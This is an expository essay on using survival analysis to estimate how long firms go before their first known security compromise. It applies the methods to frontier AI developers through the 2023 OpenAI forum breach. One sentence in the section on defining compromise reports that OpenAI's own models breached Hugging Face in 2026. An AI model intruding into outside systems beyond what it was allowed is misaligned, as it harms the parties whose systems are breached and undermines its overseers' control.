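# Survival analysis of the time to a firm's first known compromise, and what it can say about frontier AI developers

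## What the method estimates and why simple incident counts fall short

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. Statisticians first used it to study deaths, hence the name, but it is now also used for relapses, divorces, loan defaults and bankruptcies. Its distinguishing feature is how it handles incomplete records, which arise because many members of the group have not had the event when the analyst looks at the data, and some never will. In a security study, the members are firms and the event is a compromise, meaning unauthorized access to a firm's systems or assets that meets the study's written event rule. Outsiders learn of only some compromises, so the analyst models the first known compromise, which is the earliest one that has become public or otherwise visible.

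Frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable of their time, could use such an estimate to decide what annual chance of compromise to plan for. Their own history is not enough to determine that chance, because there are few such firms and most have existed for only a few years. The usual fallback is a pooled rate, which is the number of incidents across a much wider set of companies divided by the number of companies. The central question is whether a model that accounts for differences between firms gives frontier AI developers a better-grounded rate than the pooled one.

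### The trouble with dividing by firms

Take an invented group of 200 firms. A hundred are old companies with ten years of records each, and a hundred are new companies with one year each. Suppose all 200 face the same underlying rate of 0.05 first known compromises per year. On average, the records will then look like this:

| Group | Firms | First known compromises | Share of firms | Firm-years | Rate per firm-year |
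|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, ten years of records | 100 | 39 | 39% | 787 | 0.05 |
| New, one year of records | 100 | 5 | 5% | 98 | 0.05 |
| All | 200 | 44 | 22% | 885 | 0.05 |

Dividing compromised firms by all firms gives 22 percent, which is neither the annual risk of any firm in the group nor its ten-year risk. The breakdown by age is worse. New firms look about eight times safer than old ones, although the only difference between them is the length of the record. The last two columns repair this by counting firm-years. A firm-year is one firm observed for one year while it could still have its first known compromise, so the old firms add up to 787 and not 1,000: each stops contributing once it has had the event. (A count of all incidents would bring in a further distortion, since a firm with five incidents would enter the total five times.)

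The same gap appears in real data. *Forecasting Bankruptcy More Accurately* (Shumway, 1999) argued for applying survival methods to failing companies. According to the textbook chapter *Survival Models*, the version published in 2001 used data on 3,182 listed firms between 1962 and 1992, with 300 bankruptcies over 39,745 firm-years. About 9.4 percent of the firms went bankrupt, but the rate was only about 0.75 percent per firm-year. Treating the first figure as an annual chance would overstate the yearly risk about twelvefold.

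### Hazard, survival and the risk set

Let T be the time from the start of a firm's clock to its first known compromise. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a firm has had no known compromise by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises.

The hazard, h(t), is the rate of first known compromise at time t among firms that have not yet had one. Formally, it is the probability that the event occurs in a short interval after t, given that it has not occurred before t, divided by the interval's length as that length shrinks to zero. Wang, Li and Reddy (2017), in *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, stress that the hazard is a rate and not a probability. It can therefore exceed 1. A hazard of 1.2 per year, constant for a year, gives a 70 percent chance of the event within that year.

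One equation connects the two quantities, and Rodríguez, in *Survival Models* (course notes from Princeton that share their title with the textbook chapter), derives it in a few steps. Let f(t) be the probability density of the event time. The hazard equals f(t) divided by S(t), because only firms that have lasted to t can have the event at t. But f(t) is also the speed at which S(t) falls, which makes the hazard equal to minus the slope of log S(t). Adding up the hazard from time 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard, H(t), and since S(0) = 1, the result is

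S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

With a constant hazard of 0.05 per year, H(10) is 0.5 and S(10) is about 0.61. The other 39 percent are the compromised old firms in the table. The same equation gives the planning figure, which is the chance that a firm with no known compromise after t years will have one in the coming year. This chance is 1 − S(t+1)/S(t), or 4.9 percent at a constant hazard of 0.05. The annual chance is close to the hazard when the hazard is low, but a hazard of 0.5 per year gives an annual chance of only 39 percent.

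The risk set, R(t), consists of the firms that are under observation and have no known compromise just before t. Any of them could have the next known compromise, so they are the right group to compare with the firm that does.

Analysts compare kinds of firm using the hazard ratio, the factor by which a difference in a covariate (a measured characteristic such as size or sector) multiplies the hazard. *survivalGPU* (Poirot-Bourdain, Van Straaten and colleagues, 2026) gives it as exp(β) for a one-unit difference, where β is the covariate's estimated coefficient. A hazard ratio of 2 doubles the hazard at every moment, but the chance of compromise over a long period less than doubles. In the invented group, doubling the hazard to 0.10 would raise the ten-year chance from 39 to 63 percent.

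### What a never-breached firm contributes

A firm with no known compromise is right-censored, which means the analyst has observed it up to a certain date and knows only that its first known compromise, if it has one, comes later. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with six subjects followed for twelve months. Two have the event, two reach the end of the study without it, and two withdraw or lose contact before then. In a study of firms, a company bought by a larger one halfway through would count as a dropout.

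The analysis should include firms with no known compromise, even though they have no event date. Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, warns against leaving such cases out because they may have characteristics that make the event much less likely. Even when all firms are alike, leaving them out makes the average time to compromise much too short. Among the 39 compromised old firms in the invented group, the average is about 4.6 years, while the true average at a hazard of 0.05 is 20 years. Rodríguez gives the general result that the hazard among only those who eventually have the event is always higher than the hazard in the whole population. An analyst who works from a breach database alone has this problem, because the database lists only breached firms.

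Survival analysis keeps the censored firms by way of the likelihood, the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the observed records under a candidate hazard. The analyst looks for the hazard that makes the records as a whole most probable. Rodríguez, in *Censoring and The Likelihood Function*, sets out what each record adds:

- A firm with its first known compromise at time t contributes h(t) × S(t). It lasted until t and then had the event.
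- A firm observed until t with no known compromise contributes S(t), the probability of lasting at least that long.

Every firm contributes S(t) to the likelihood because it lasted until t, and a compromised firm's term is also multiplied by the hazard at t. The full likelihood is the product of these terms over all firms.

One year without a known compromise is very weak evidence that a firm's hazard is low, while ten years is much stronger evidence. If the hazard is either 0.05 or 0.20 per year, the probability of ten years without a known compromise is 0.61 at the lower hazard and 0.14 at the higher, so such a record favors the lower hazard by a factor of about 4.5. For a single year, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.82, a factor of less than 1.2.

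Frontier AI developers are difficult to judge on their own record. If six developers each had five years of history, 30 firm-years in all, the probability of no known compromise would be 55 percent at an annual hazard of 0.02, 22 percent at 0.05 and 5 percent at 0.10. A record with no known compromises would therefore not be enough to distinguish a 2 percent annual risk from a 5 percent one with any confidence.

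Using the S(t) term for a censored firm requires that the end of observation carry no information about the firm's later prospects, a condition statisticians call non-informative censoring. A study that ends on a fixed calendar date easily meets this condition, but mergers and closures may not. The textbook chapter *Survival Models* gives the example of a bankruptcy study that depends on firms filing adequate financial statements. Weak firms are more likely both to fail and to stop filing. A security study would have the same problem if a small company closed after an intrusion it never disclosed, because the company would leave the data as a censored case at about the time of its event. Chen's version of the assumption is somewhat easier to meet because it requires the censoring time and event time to be independent only among cases with the same characteristics, so good covariates help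 here as well.

### From life tables to security

Survival analysis began with tables of deaths. John Graunt published what may have been the first life table, for London, in 1662. His records gave causes of death but no ages, and as Chen recounts, Graunt largely guessed the ages from the causes. In 1693 Halley used a life table from what is now Wrocław to work out how to price annuities. Actuaries kept dividing time into coarse blocks, such as one or five years, until well after the Second World War. According to Aalen, Andersen and colleagues (2010), in *History of applications of martingales in survival analysis*, Kaplan and Meier realized in 1958 that the old calculation worked just as well for arbitrarily short intervals. This suited clinical trials, in which doctors followed fairly small numbers of patients from day to day. In 1972 David Cox showed how to adjust for covariates, using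 a model in which the covariates multiply a baseline hazard of any shape. Shumway applied hazard models to firms in his work on bankruptcy, and security researchers began using them in the 2000s. Ryan and Ryan (2005), in *Proportional Hazards in Information Security*, proposed relating the survival times of computer systems to their countermeasures and exposure. *Attributing Hacks* (2016) applied hazard regression to websites, and Farris, Sullivan and Cybenko (2017), in *Vulnerability survival analysis*, fitted Cox's model to vulnerability data from a working IT environment. Fewer studies use whole organizations as the unit. Vanderbilt University (2013) reported on a study of 2,386 US hospitals over five years, which linked proactive security investment to lower failure rates than investment made in reaction to breaches.

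### What a firm-level model would have to add

Adjusting for exposure is the easier improvement, and much of it does not require a regression. Dividing by firm-years was enough to remove the false eightfold gap between old and new firms. Still, analysts have often made no such adjustment. Shumway criticized the single-period model of bankruptcy, which takes one snapshot of each firm, ignores how long the firm was at risk, and treats a company that disappeared in a merger as healthy. Most forecasters took a bankrupt firm's snapshot from the year before it failed and discarded its earlier, healthier years. Shumway argued that the resulting probabilities are biased and also inconsistent, meaning that more data would not bring them closer to the truth. In his own hazard models, about half of the accounting ratios that earlier researchers had relied on had no statistically significant relation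 to bankruptcy. A security analyst could easily make the same mistake by profiling breached firms just before the breach and all other firms at an arbitrary date.

Covariates are harder to handle. If the new firms in the invented example instead face a hazard of 0.10, twice that of the old ones, they will have about 10 first known compromises over 95 firm-years in their single year. By share of firms with a known compromise, they still look four times safer than the old firms, at 10 percent against 39 percent. Counting firm-years does better, but the pooled rate for all 200 firms is 0.056, which suggests an annual chance of about 5.4 percent for a new firm whose real chance is 9.5 percent. Adding another 900 old firms would lower the pooled rate to 0.051 without any change in the new firms, because the rate depends on the mix of firms in the sample. A model with one covariate, whether a firm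 is old or new, would separate the two hazards and give a ratio of about 2.

It is much less certain that real covariates separate firms this cleanly. In *Survival of the safest*, Whitman, Kriletic and colleagues set out to study breaches at Fortune 1000 companies from 2005 to 2019, partly because the odds ratios used in earlier research don't account for time. Their preliminary analysis of 500 companies found a higher hazard in finance and healthcare than in energy and communications, and a higher hazard at more profitable firms. The sensitivity of the information a firm handled had no significant effect. These results rest on 31 events, which are enough to suggest that sector matters but far too few to estimate the effects of many characteristics. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) used a hazard model of the days between reported breaches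 from 2005 through 2016. Its data were also too sparse to model each type of breach separately, so it combined all types in a single estimate.

With so few events, the pooled rate has an advantage because it uses all of them to estimate one number. A model that spreads 31 events over six or seven characteristics can produce a rate that matches a particular firm's description but is further from the truth than the pooled rate. A firm-level model is better grounded only if it predicts compromises more accurately than the pooled rate does among firms that were not used to fit it.

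## Defining the event, the starting point and the dates

Before collecting any data, an analyst should write down what counts as a compromise, from what date to measure each firm's time to compromise, and which date to record for the event. The definition of a compromise alone can change the estimated hazard more than tenfold, and an analyst who chooses it after seeing the data can unintentionally influence the result.

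A breach at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shows how much these choices matter. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times report that made the breach public.

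### What counts as a compromise

Published counts rarely use the definition a study needs. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which compiles cases from almost a hundred contributors, defines an incident as an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information asset, and a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorized party. The report covers more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were breaches. Neither definition is the same as unauthorized access. A flood of traffic that knocks a website offline is an incident even though nobody got in, and a month-long intrusion into a network is not a breach if there is no proof that the intruder copied anything.

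The event could be defined as any reported incident, an intrusion into internal systems, an intrusion attributed to a state, or the theft of a named asset. For an AI developer, the named asset would probably be model weights, the numbers learned in training that someone would need to run a copy of the model. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) asked the same businesses about several kinds of event over the previous 12 months, so it gives a sense of how much the hazard depends on the definition. The hazards below are −log(1 − share), where the share is the proportion of large businesses that reported the event. This formula assumes that the hazard is constant and equal for all large businesses.

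| Event rule | Large UK businesses affected in 12 months | Hazard per year | Is the OpenAI forum breach an event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 69% | 1.17 | Yes |
| Outsider access to files or networks | 3% | 0.03 | Yes |
| State-attributed intrusion | No figure | No figure | No: executives believed the hacker was a private individual |
| Loss or theft of assets, trade secrets or intellectual property | About 2% | 0.02 | Yes for design details, no for model weights |

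The hazard for any breach or attack is nearly forty times the hazard for outsider access. Much of the gap comes from phishing, which 63 percent of large businesses reported and which in this survey includes merely receiving a fraudulent email. At a hazard of 1.17 a year, a large business would have its first event after about ten months on average, and the timing would be little evidence of how well it protects anything valuable. The narrow rules have too few events. The sample included 155 large businesses, so the 3 percent reporting outsider access are about five firms, and the theft figure is based on about three.

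The rule also affects comparisons between firms. Large businesses have about twice the hazard of businesses overall if the event is any breach or attack, and about three times the hazard if it is outsider access. The true ratio for outsider access could be quite different, because the survey's percentages are very small and heavily rounded.

An intrusion attributed to a state is close to what many people fear for AI developers, but using it as the event depends on someone investigating the intrusion and naming the attacker. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that Verizon linked 15 percent of external actors in its 2026 data to states. Taken at face value, this would make the hazard of a state-attributed intrusion about a seventh of the hazard of any outside intrusion. Intrusions that nobody attributes would count as non-events, and a firm with only a criminal intrusion would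 stay in the risk set.

Intrusion into internal systems is probably the best main rule for a study aimed at AI developers. It excludes failed phishing emails and doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker. The analyst can apply the theft rule in a separate analysis.

The written definition of a compromise still has to settle some cases. Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 an engineer pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations unencrypted. That weakness becomes a compromise only if someone exploits it. The decision on insiders affects the numbers more, because 6 percent of large UK businesses reported unauthorized access by staff and 3 percent by outsiders, so including staff could as much as triple the rate. The definition should also cover intrusions by AI models, since OpenAI's own models breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI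 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### When the clock starts

A hazard at time t means little until the analyst has chosen a starting point for t. Most studies use Cox's regression model. As *Time Scales in Epidemiological Analysis* (Chalise, Chicken and McGee, 2015) explains, this model uses time only to order the events and to determine the risk set at each one. A different time scale therefore gives each compromised firm a different comparison group.

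On a calendar clock, the comparison group for a firm compromised in March 2023 is every firm under observation with no known compromise by then. All of them faced the attack tools of that month, so the analyst does not have to model how those tools changed. But the firms have no common starting point, so a survival curve drawn in calendar time has no useful meaning.

Firm age is easy to look up, and measuring time by it makes sense if young companies have weaker security. But attackers have no obvious reason to care how old a company is. If a software company began training frontier models at age 30, the period that matters most would start then, yet the analysis would compare the company with other 30-year-old firms that have nothing comparable to steal.

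Time since the firm became a worthwhile target is closest to the source of the risk, and it can differ greatly from firm age. The forum intrusion came just over seven years after OpenAI's founding in December 2015, but only a few months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The date is hard to choose without hindsight. The 2020 release of GPT-3, an earlier language model, is also a defensible start, and it would put the intrusion more than two and a half years after the starting point. If an analyst treats the first attack as evidence that a firm had become a target, the starting date depends on the outcome being studied. The starting rule needs to work equally well for firms with no known compromise. For example, it could use the date a firm first trained a model with more than a stated amount of computing power. Where no such rule is available, *Modelling time to event with observations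 made at arbitrary times* (2011) cites an argument for using age or calendar time instead.

Many firms' records will begin some time after the starting point, which is called delayed entry. A company founded in 1985 whose breach records start in 2005 should join the risk set at age 20, because nobody would have recorded a compromise at age 5. Chalise and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring delayed entry by modeling the link between blood pressure and deaths from heart disease in 54 groups of people, using both time since joining the study and age. The age-based estimate differed significantly from the time-in-study estimate in 40 groups when they ignored delayed entry, but in only 3 when they allowed for it. In five groups, ignoring delayed entry made high blood pressure look protective.

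Calendar trends can mislead even when the time scale is sound. *The choice of time scales in survival analysis has implications* (Vilsmeier, Büchele and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 29,607 older patients with fractures in German hospitals to examine whether a hospital's certification as a specialist trauma center was linked to mortality. In calendar time, treatment after certification had a hazard ratio of 1.13 and looked harmful. In time since admission the ratio was 1.04, which was not statistically significant, and in a model with both time scales it was 1.00. The apparent harm came from using calendar time, because death was most likely just after admission and patients from before certification had entered earlier. On any date when both groups were being followed, those earlier patients tended to be past the period of highest risk.

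The same thing could easily happen with AI developers, which enter any long study of firms late. If firms are most vulnerable soon after they become targets, measuring time only by the calendar will make working on AI look more dangerous than it is. If the hazard instead rises the longer a firm has been a target, working on AI will look safer than it is.

A study that mixes AI developers with older companies should therefore use both clocks. *Modelling multiple time-scales with flexible parametric survival models* gives the basic form:

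log h = p(calendar time) + s(time as a target) + βx,

where p and s can be curves of any shape and x is a covariate. A simpler version divides each firm's record into calendar years and into bands of time as a target, and estimates a separate level for each. Recording only the year a firm entered the study is usually not enough. It can account for a hazard that grows by the same percentage every year, but not for a sudden jump, such as the one a new disclosure law might cause.

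### Three dates for one intrusion

An intrusion begins on one date, the firm discovers it on another, and the public may learn of it much later. The forum breach began in early 2023, but neither the exact date nor the date of discovery is public. OpenAI executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI. They also did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, after a former employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had alluded to it on a podcast. OpenAI then told the technology site TechRepublic that it had fixed the underlying issue (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*).

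A news report can give the date staff learned of an intrusion as the date it happened. *OpenAI Failed to Report 2023 Hack, No Customer Data Taken* (Wodecki, 2024) placed the intrusion in April 2023, the month when staff learned of it. A researcher relying on that article alone would have recorded a date that could be months late, with no sign that it was uncertain.

A study that closed in December 2023 would have missed the breach and coded OpenAI as censored. If its clock had started on January 1, 2020, OpenAI would have contributed S(4), the probability of four years without a known compromise, which is 0.82 at a hazard of 0.05 and 0.45 at a hazard of 0.20. That record would have been 1.8 times as likely under the lower hazard. With the intrusion correctly placed between January and April 2023, OpenAI's record is about 2.5 times as likely under the higher hazard.

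A partial remedy is to set two closing dates. The analyst could count intrusions that began by December 2023 but keep looking for reports of them until December 2025. This would include the forum breach, which took about 15 to 18 months to become public, but not compromises still secret in December 2025.

Using the disclosure date as the event date would avoid the uncertainty, since that date is usually exact. But it would keep OpenAI in the risk set for more than a year after the intrusion, and it would match the event with the company's size and security spending in 2024 rather than at the time of the attack. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven simulations to assess the impact of study imperfections in time-to-event analyses*, describe the same problem in a study of sedative use and temporary cognitive impairment, which doctors could detect only at clinic visits.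 A patient who was taking the drug when the impairment began may have stopped by the date the analyst assigns to it. Such mismatches are likely to make the link look weaker than it is, by an amount that depends partly on how often patients visit the clinic and how their drug use changes.

### When only a range of dates is known

An event is interval-censored when the analyst knows only that it happened after one time, L, and no later than another, R. Its contribution to the likelihood is the probability of lasting past L minus the probability of lasting past R:

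S(L) − S(R).

For the forum breach, L is the start of January 2023 and R is the end of April. With a hazard of 0.05 and the clock that began in 2020, the contribution is 0.861 − 0.846, or about 0.014. If R is infinite, the formula becomes S(L), the term for a right-censored firm. If L is zero, it becomes 1 − S(R), which applies when a firm finds an intruder but doesn't know how long the intruder has been there.

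*Attributing Hacks*, by Ziqi Liu and colleagues, applies this to websites. The hacked sites came from two blacklists, which are third-party lists of sites identified as malicious or compromised. A listing shows that a hacker had taken over the site by then, but not when. Liu and colleagues therefore set R to the time of listing and L to the last time the site was known to be clean. About 49,000 blacklisted sites had usable archived copies. For comparison, Liu and colleagues used 336,671 archived copies of randomly sampled .com sites, which they checked against the blacklists and treated as right-censored.

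In their model, each feature of a site's code adds its own amount to the hazard, and that amount can jump on particular dates. This suits website attacks, which often come in campaigns against one version of a program. For example, the estimated hazard for sites running version 3.5.1 of WordPress, a publishing program, jumped around February 2013. The model predicted hacks on sites not used to fit it better than Cox's model did, but the Cox version had effects that stayed constant over time and an assumed baseline, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from handling the dates properly.

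A firm's compromise is harder to date than a website's because nobody keeps a public archive of firms' internal networks. A forensic review that finds no compromise could supply L, but outsiders will seldom know of one. Many intervals will therefore be long, and an analyst may be tempted to treat the midpoint of each as the exact date.

Whether midpoints are acceptable depends on what the study is for. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* reports that midpoints can distort the early part of a survival curve but do not bias the share of patients with a recurrence by the end of the trial, as long as censoring is independent. Midpoints can distort estimates of covariate effects far more. In one simulated setting in *Semiparametric accelerated failure time models with time-varying covariates under partly interval censoring*, the 95 percent confidence interval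 for one coefficient contained the true value in 95 percent of runs when the model used the full intervals, and in fewer than 1 percent when it used midpoints. Midpoints are probably adequate for a rough ten-year rate, but an analyst who wants to know whether security spending lowers the hazard should keep the full intervals.

### What happens after the first event

A firm leaves the risk set at its first known compromise, and the model excludes everything that happens to it afterwards. Under a broad definition of the event, this discards most of the data. Only 19 percent of the affected businesses in the UK government survey had a single breach or attack in the year, while 29 percent had one at least weekly.

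A first-event analysis also ignores a serious compromise that follows a minor one. Under the intrusion rule, OpenAI leaves the risk set in early 2023, so a theft of its model weights in 2024 would not have changed the estimate. This is another reason to analyze theft separately, keeping OpenAI in the risk set after the forum breach. A first-event model cannot estimate OpenAI's chance of another intrusion, because the company has already had its first.

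Compromises after a firm's first need a recurrent-event model, which keeps the firm under observation after each one. Adding them to an ordinary model as if they came from new firms would make the margins of error too narrow, because compromises at the same firm are related. The attacker may have left a way back in, or the firm may have tightened its security, and some firms are weaker than others throughout. A recurrent-event model can let the hazard depend on earlier compromises and include a term for each firm's lasting tendency to have them.

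*The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, which modeled the days between breaches, strongly rejected a constant hazard. A breach may change the risk of the next one. Alternatively, each firm may have a constant hazard that differs from other firms', since a mixture of high-risk and low-risk firms also produces gaps that no single constant hazard can fit. For firms with no breach, the study assumed an average wait of 3,651 days, about ten years, instead of estimating the rate from their records. A standard survival model would have used the S(t) term for those firms.

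## Choosing the firms and the period each is at risk

A breach database lists only firms that have had a breach, so the analyst must find the others elsewhere. It is safest to choose the firms first, from a source unrelated to breaches, and then look up which of them appear in the incident records. If known compromises affect which firms are chosen, they also affect the estimated rate.

The choice of which firms to count can change the estimated rate greatly. NAIC (2023), the association of US state insurance regulators, matched a commercial incident database to its own register of insurers and found 2,566 incidents at 541 insurers between 2012 and 2022. Dividing by all 7,602 insurers and 11 years gives 3.1 percent a year, the rate NAIC reported. Counting only the affected insurers would have given 43 percent.

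### How a breach database inflates the rate

Suppose 1,000 firms each have incidents at a rate of 2 percent a year, and the records cover ten years. On average there will be 200 incidents at 181 firms, because some firms have more than one. An analyst who sees only those 181 firms will divide 200 incidents by 1,810 firm-years and get 11 percent a year instead of 2 percent.

The general formula takes three steps. If N firms have incidents at a rate r over T years, the expected number of incidents is NrT. The share of firms with at least one is 1 − exp(−rT), so the database lists N(1 − exp(−rT)) firms. Dividing the incidents by the listed firms and by T gives the apparent rate:

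r / (1 − exp(−rT)).

As r approaches zero, this approaches 1/T rather than zero, because the database includes only firms that have had at least one incident. With ten years of records, a true annual rate of 0.1 percent looks like 10 percent, while a true rate of 20 percent looks like 23 percent, since most firms with frequent incidents are in the database anyway. A 200-fold difference between two kinds of firm shrinks to a factor of 2.3. A hazard model fitted only to firms in the database would have the same problem, and could easily lead an analyst to conclude that size or sector hardly matters.

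The formula assumes that all firms have the same rate. If the rates differ, a few firms have many of the incidents, so fewer firms enter the database and the bias gets worse. For the insurers, the formula predicts an apparent rate of 11 percent instead of the actual 43 percent, because the affected insurers had nearly five incidents each.

Counting only first known compromises makes the bias even larger. At a true rate of 2 percent a year, the listed firms have their first known compromise after 4.8 years on average, so the apparent hazard is about 21 percent a year. Statisticians call this sampling right truncation, because firms whose first known compromise comes after the records end never enter the sample. *A framework for leveraging machine learning tools to estimate personalized survival curves* (2022) describes it as a source of sampling bias similar to delayed entry.

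### Cyentia's two denominators

The Cyentia Institute is a research firm that estimates how often organizations have security incidents. Its *Information Risk Insights Study* (2022) makes the bias easy to see because it calculates the annual chance of at least one incident once for all registered US firms and once for only the firms in its incident database. The last column below gives the predicted database figure, which is the annual chance for all US firms divided by the ten-year chance that the annual chance implies.

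| Annual revenue | All US firms | Database firms only | Predicted for database firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $100 billion | 29.30% | 29.33% | 30.2% |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 14.20% | 21.93% | 18.1% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 6.56% | 17.04% | 13.3% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2.18% | 12.95% | 11.0% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.46% | 11.53% | 10.2% |

The prediction is fairly close throughout, though most of the actual figures are somewhat higher, as one would expect if firms within a revenue band differ from each other. For the smallest firms, nearly all of the 11.53 percent comes from the choice of denominator. Cyentia called the two columns lower and upper bounds and acknowledged that the upper one is probably an overestimate. It objected to the lower one because some registered firms may not use information technology or may not have to disclose incidents.

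Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses only the database denominator. It draws on more than 150,000 incidents from 2008 through 2024, which the data company Zywave compiled from breach disclosures, company filings, litigation and freedom of information requests. The incidents include accidental disclosures and system failures as well as intrusions. Cyentia counted each organization's incidents in overlapping 12-month windows, then fitted random effects models, which allow the rate to vary between groups and over time. The modeled chance that a typical organization has at least one incident in a year rose from 2.5 percent in 2008 to 9.3 percent in 2024.

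Much of that level could come from the method. If every organization in a database had exactly one incident in 17 years, the average would be 5.9 percent a year, however rare incidents were among firms in general. Cyentia's estimates fall on both sides of that value. The upward trend is better evidence, because a constant denominator cannot produce a rise. But the trend covers only publicly known incidents, and Cyentia attributes part of their early growth to new disclosure laws.

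Cyentia defends the choice by arguing that firms prone to future incidents have probably had one already, and that a cautious figure serves risk managers better. This may be reasonable for an old company with a long public record, but it is a poor fit for a young AI developer with no known incident, which the denominator would leave out.

The 2025 edition also gives two very different measures of how incidents vary with company size. The number of incidents relative to the number of firms in each revenue band has a score of 620 for companies above $100 billion and 0.53 for those below $10 million, a ratio of almost 1,200. The annual chance of at least one incident, relative to the median for all organizations, has scores of 3.46 and 0.60 for the same bands, a ratio of less than 6.

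The scores make more sense as each band's share of incidents divided by its share of firms than as incidents per company, which is how Cyentia describes the 620. Cyentia's description is hard to believe because there are millions of small companies, and half an incident for each would far exceed the roughly 12,000 incidents a year in the public record. If the scores are ratios of shares, the first gradient includes repeat incidents and compares them with all firms, while the second counts only whether an organization had any incident in a year and appears to cover only organizations in the database. The change of denominator probably explains most of the gap, since in the 2022 table that change alone reduced the ratio between the largest and smallest bands from 64 to 2.5.

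Even the trend for the largest companies is unclear. Their annual chance of an incident fell by 50 percent according to the key findings in the Cyentia Institute's 2025 edition, but by a third according to its chapter on probability.

An AI developer that looked up its own sector would run into the same problem. The 2025 edition gives information companies an 8.4 percent annual chance of an incident. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020), which used all US firms with at least $1 million in revenue as the denominator, gives 0.80 percent. For manufacturers, the figures are 11.2 percent in the 2025 edition and 0.10 percent in the 2020 edition. The editions cover different years, but the modeled chance for a typical organization less than quadrupled from 2008 to 2024, so time alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold or hundredfold difference.

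### Fixing the list in advance

A past stock index or company ranking is a convenient source of firms to study. The analyst could take the 2010 Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, and follow every company on it, including those that later shrank, failed or were bought. For part of its 2020 report, the Cyentia Institute instead took the 2019 ranking and looked back over the previous decade. This approach avoids choosing companies because they had a breach, but it favors survivors. It would miss a company that collapsed in 2015 after an intrusion, and it would treat a company that grew into the ranking in 2018 as one of the largest even in years when it was much smaller.

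More than 60 percent of the companies on the 2019 list had an incident during the decade, and about 24 percent had one in an average year. If every company had the same independent 24 percent chance each year, about 94 percent would have had an incident within ten years, so many of each year's incidents must have been at companies that had already had one. The ten-year share is more useful for a study of first known compromises, and 60 percent corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.09 a year.

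*Survival of the safest*, by Whitman and colleagues, is the closest published precedent for a firm-level survival study. It covered the first 500 companies from the Fortune 1000 and took its 31 events from Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit whose database then contained more than 9,000 incidents. The overall risk rose over the years studied. Whitman and colleagues had expected companies with sensitive information to have a higher hazard, but the estimated hazard was lower, although the difference was not statistically significant. They suggested that such companies may attract more attacks and stop most of them.

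They also acknowledged that their sample was slightly biased, because a comprehensive but manageable list of the firms at risk is hard to find, and the free Fortune list contains too many top companies. The results may not apply to smaller firms, such as an AI developer with valuable models but little revenue, which would not have been on the list.

The two Fortune 1000 studies report very different incident rates. Whitman and colleagues found events at no more than 6 percent of companies over about 15 years, while Cyentia found them at more than 60 percent over ten. The Whitman data were preliminary, which could explain part of the difference, but the studies also used different incident databases and probably different rules for what counts as an event. A well-chosen list of firms settles the denominator, but the rate will still be too low if the database misses incidents.

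A revenue cut-off gives a broader list than a ranking. Cyentia left US firms with less than $1 million in revenue out of its 2020 sector estimates because their incidents often go unreported. The analyst should apply the cut-off to revenue at the time a firm enters the study, since using today's revenue would again favor firms that survived and grew. In a study of AI developers, revenue is also an imperfect guide to how much a capable attacker would gain from what a firm holds. Also including firms that meet another threshold, such as a minimum amount of investment raised, would bring in young companies that have expensive technology but few sales.

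An industry register can be more complete, because firms often have to be on it to operate, but matching names is difficult. NAIC started with 4,475 incidents at US insurance-related companies and matched 2,566 of them to registered insurers. Many of the rest may have involved agents and brokers, who do not belong in the study. But any insurer whose incident failed to match would look as if it had never had one.

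### When a firm's record starts

Each firm on the list needs an entry date, the first day a compromise would count as an event in the data. This is the latest of three dates: when the firm's clock started, when it joined the list, and when reliable incident records began. The analyst should also search for known compromises before the entry date and leave out any firm that had one, because it is no longer at risk of its first.

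Delayed entry changes what each record contributes to the likelihood. As Brilleman, Elci and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Survival Analysis Using the rstanarm R Package*, explain, the analyst needs the probability of surviving to time t given that the firm had already survived to its entry time:

S(t) / S(entry).

A firm whose clock started in 2010, whose records began in 2016, and which had no known compromise by 2024 contributes S(14)/S(6) to the likelihood. At a constant hazard of 0.05 per year, that is 0.50/0.74, or 0.67, the probability of eight years without a known compromise. If the firm instead had its first known compromise t years after its clock started, it would contribute h(t) × S(t)/S(6). The six years before 2016 cancel out in both cases.

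Without this correction, the analysis counts years in which nobody could have recorded a compromise as safe. With 100 such firms, about 33 would have their first known compromise between 2016 and 2024, over 659 firm-years. Adding six earlier years for each firm raises the total to 1,259 firm-years and lowers the estimated hazard from 0.05 to 0.026.

Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, ran a simulation in which 42 percent of subjects had their event before observation began and so never appeared in the data. The true median time to the event was 25. The estimated median was 31 when they ignored delayed entry and 24 when they counted subjects as at risk only after they entered observation. They also warn that the corrected curve can be unreliable when few subjects are under observation at early times, because an error there affects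 every later point. A study that measures time from when a firm became a worthwhile target could have this problem if most of its firms enter observation late.

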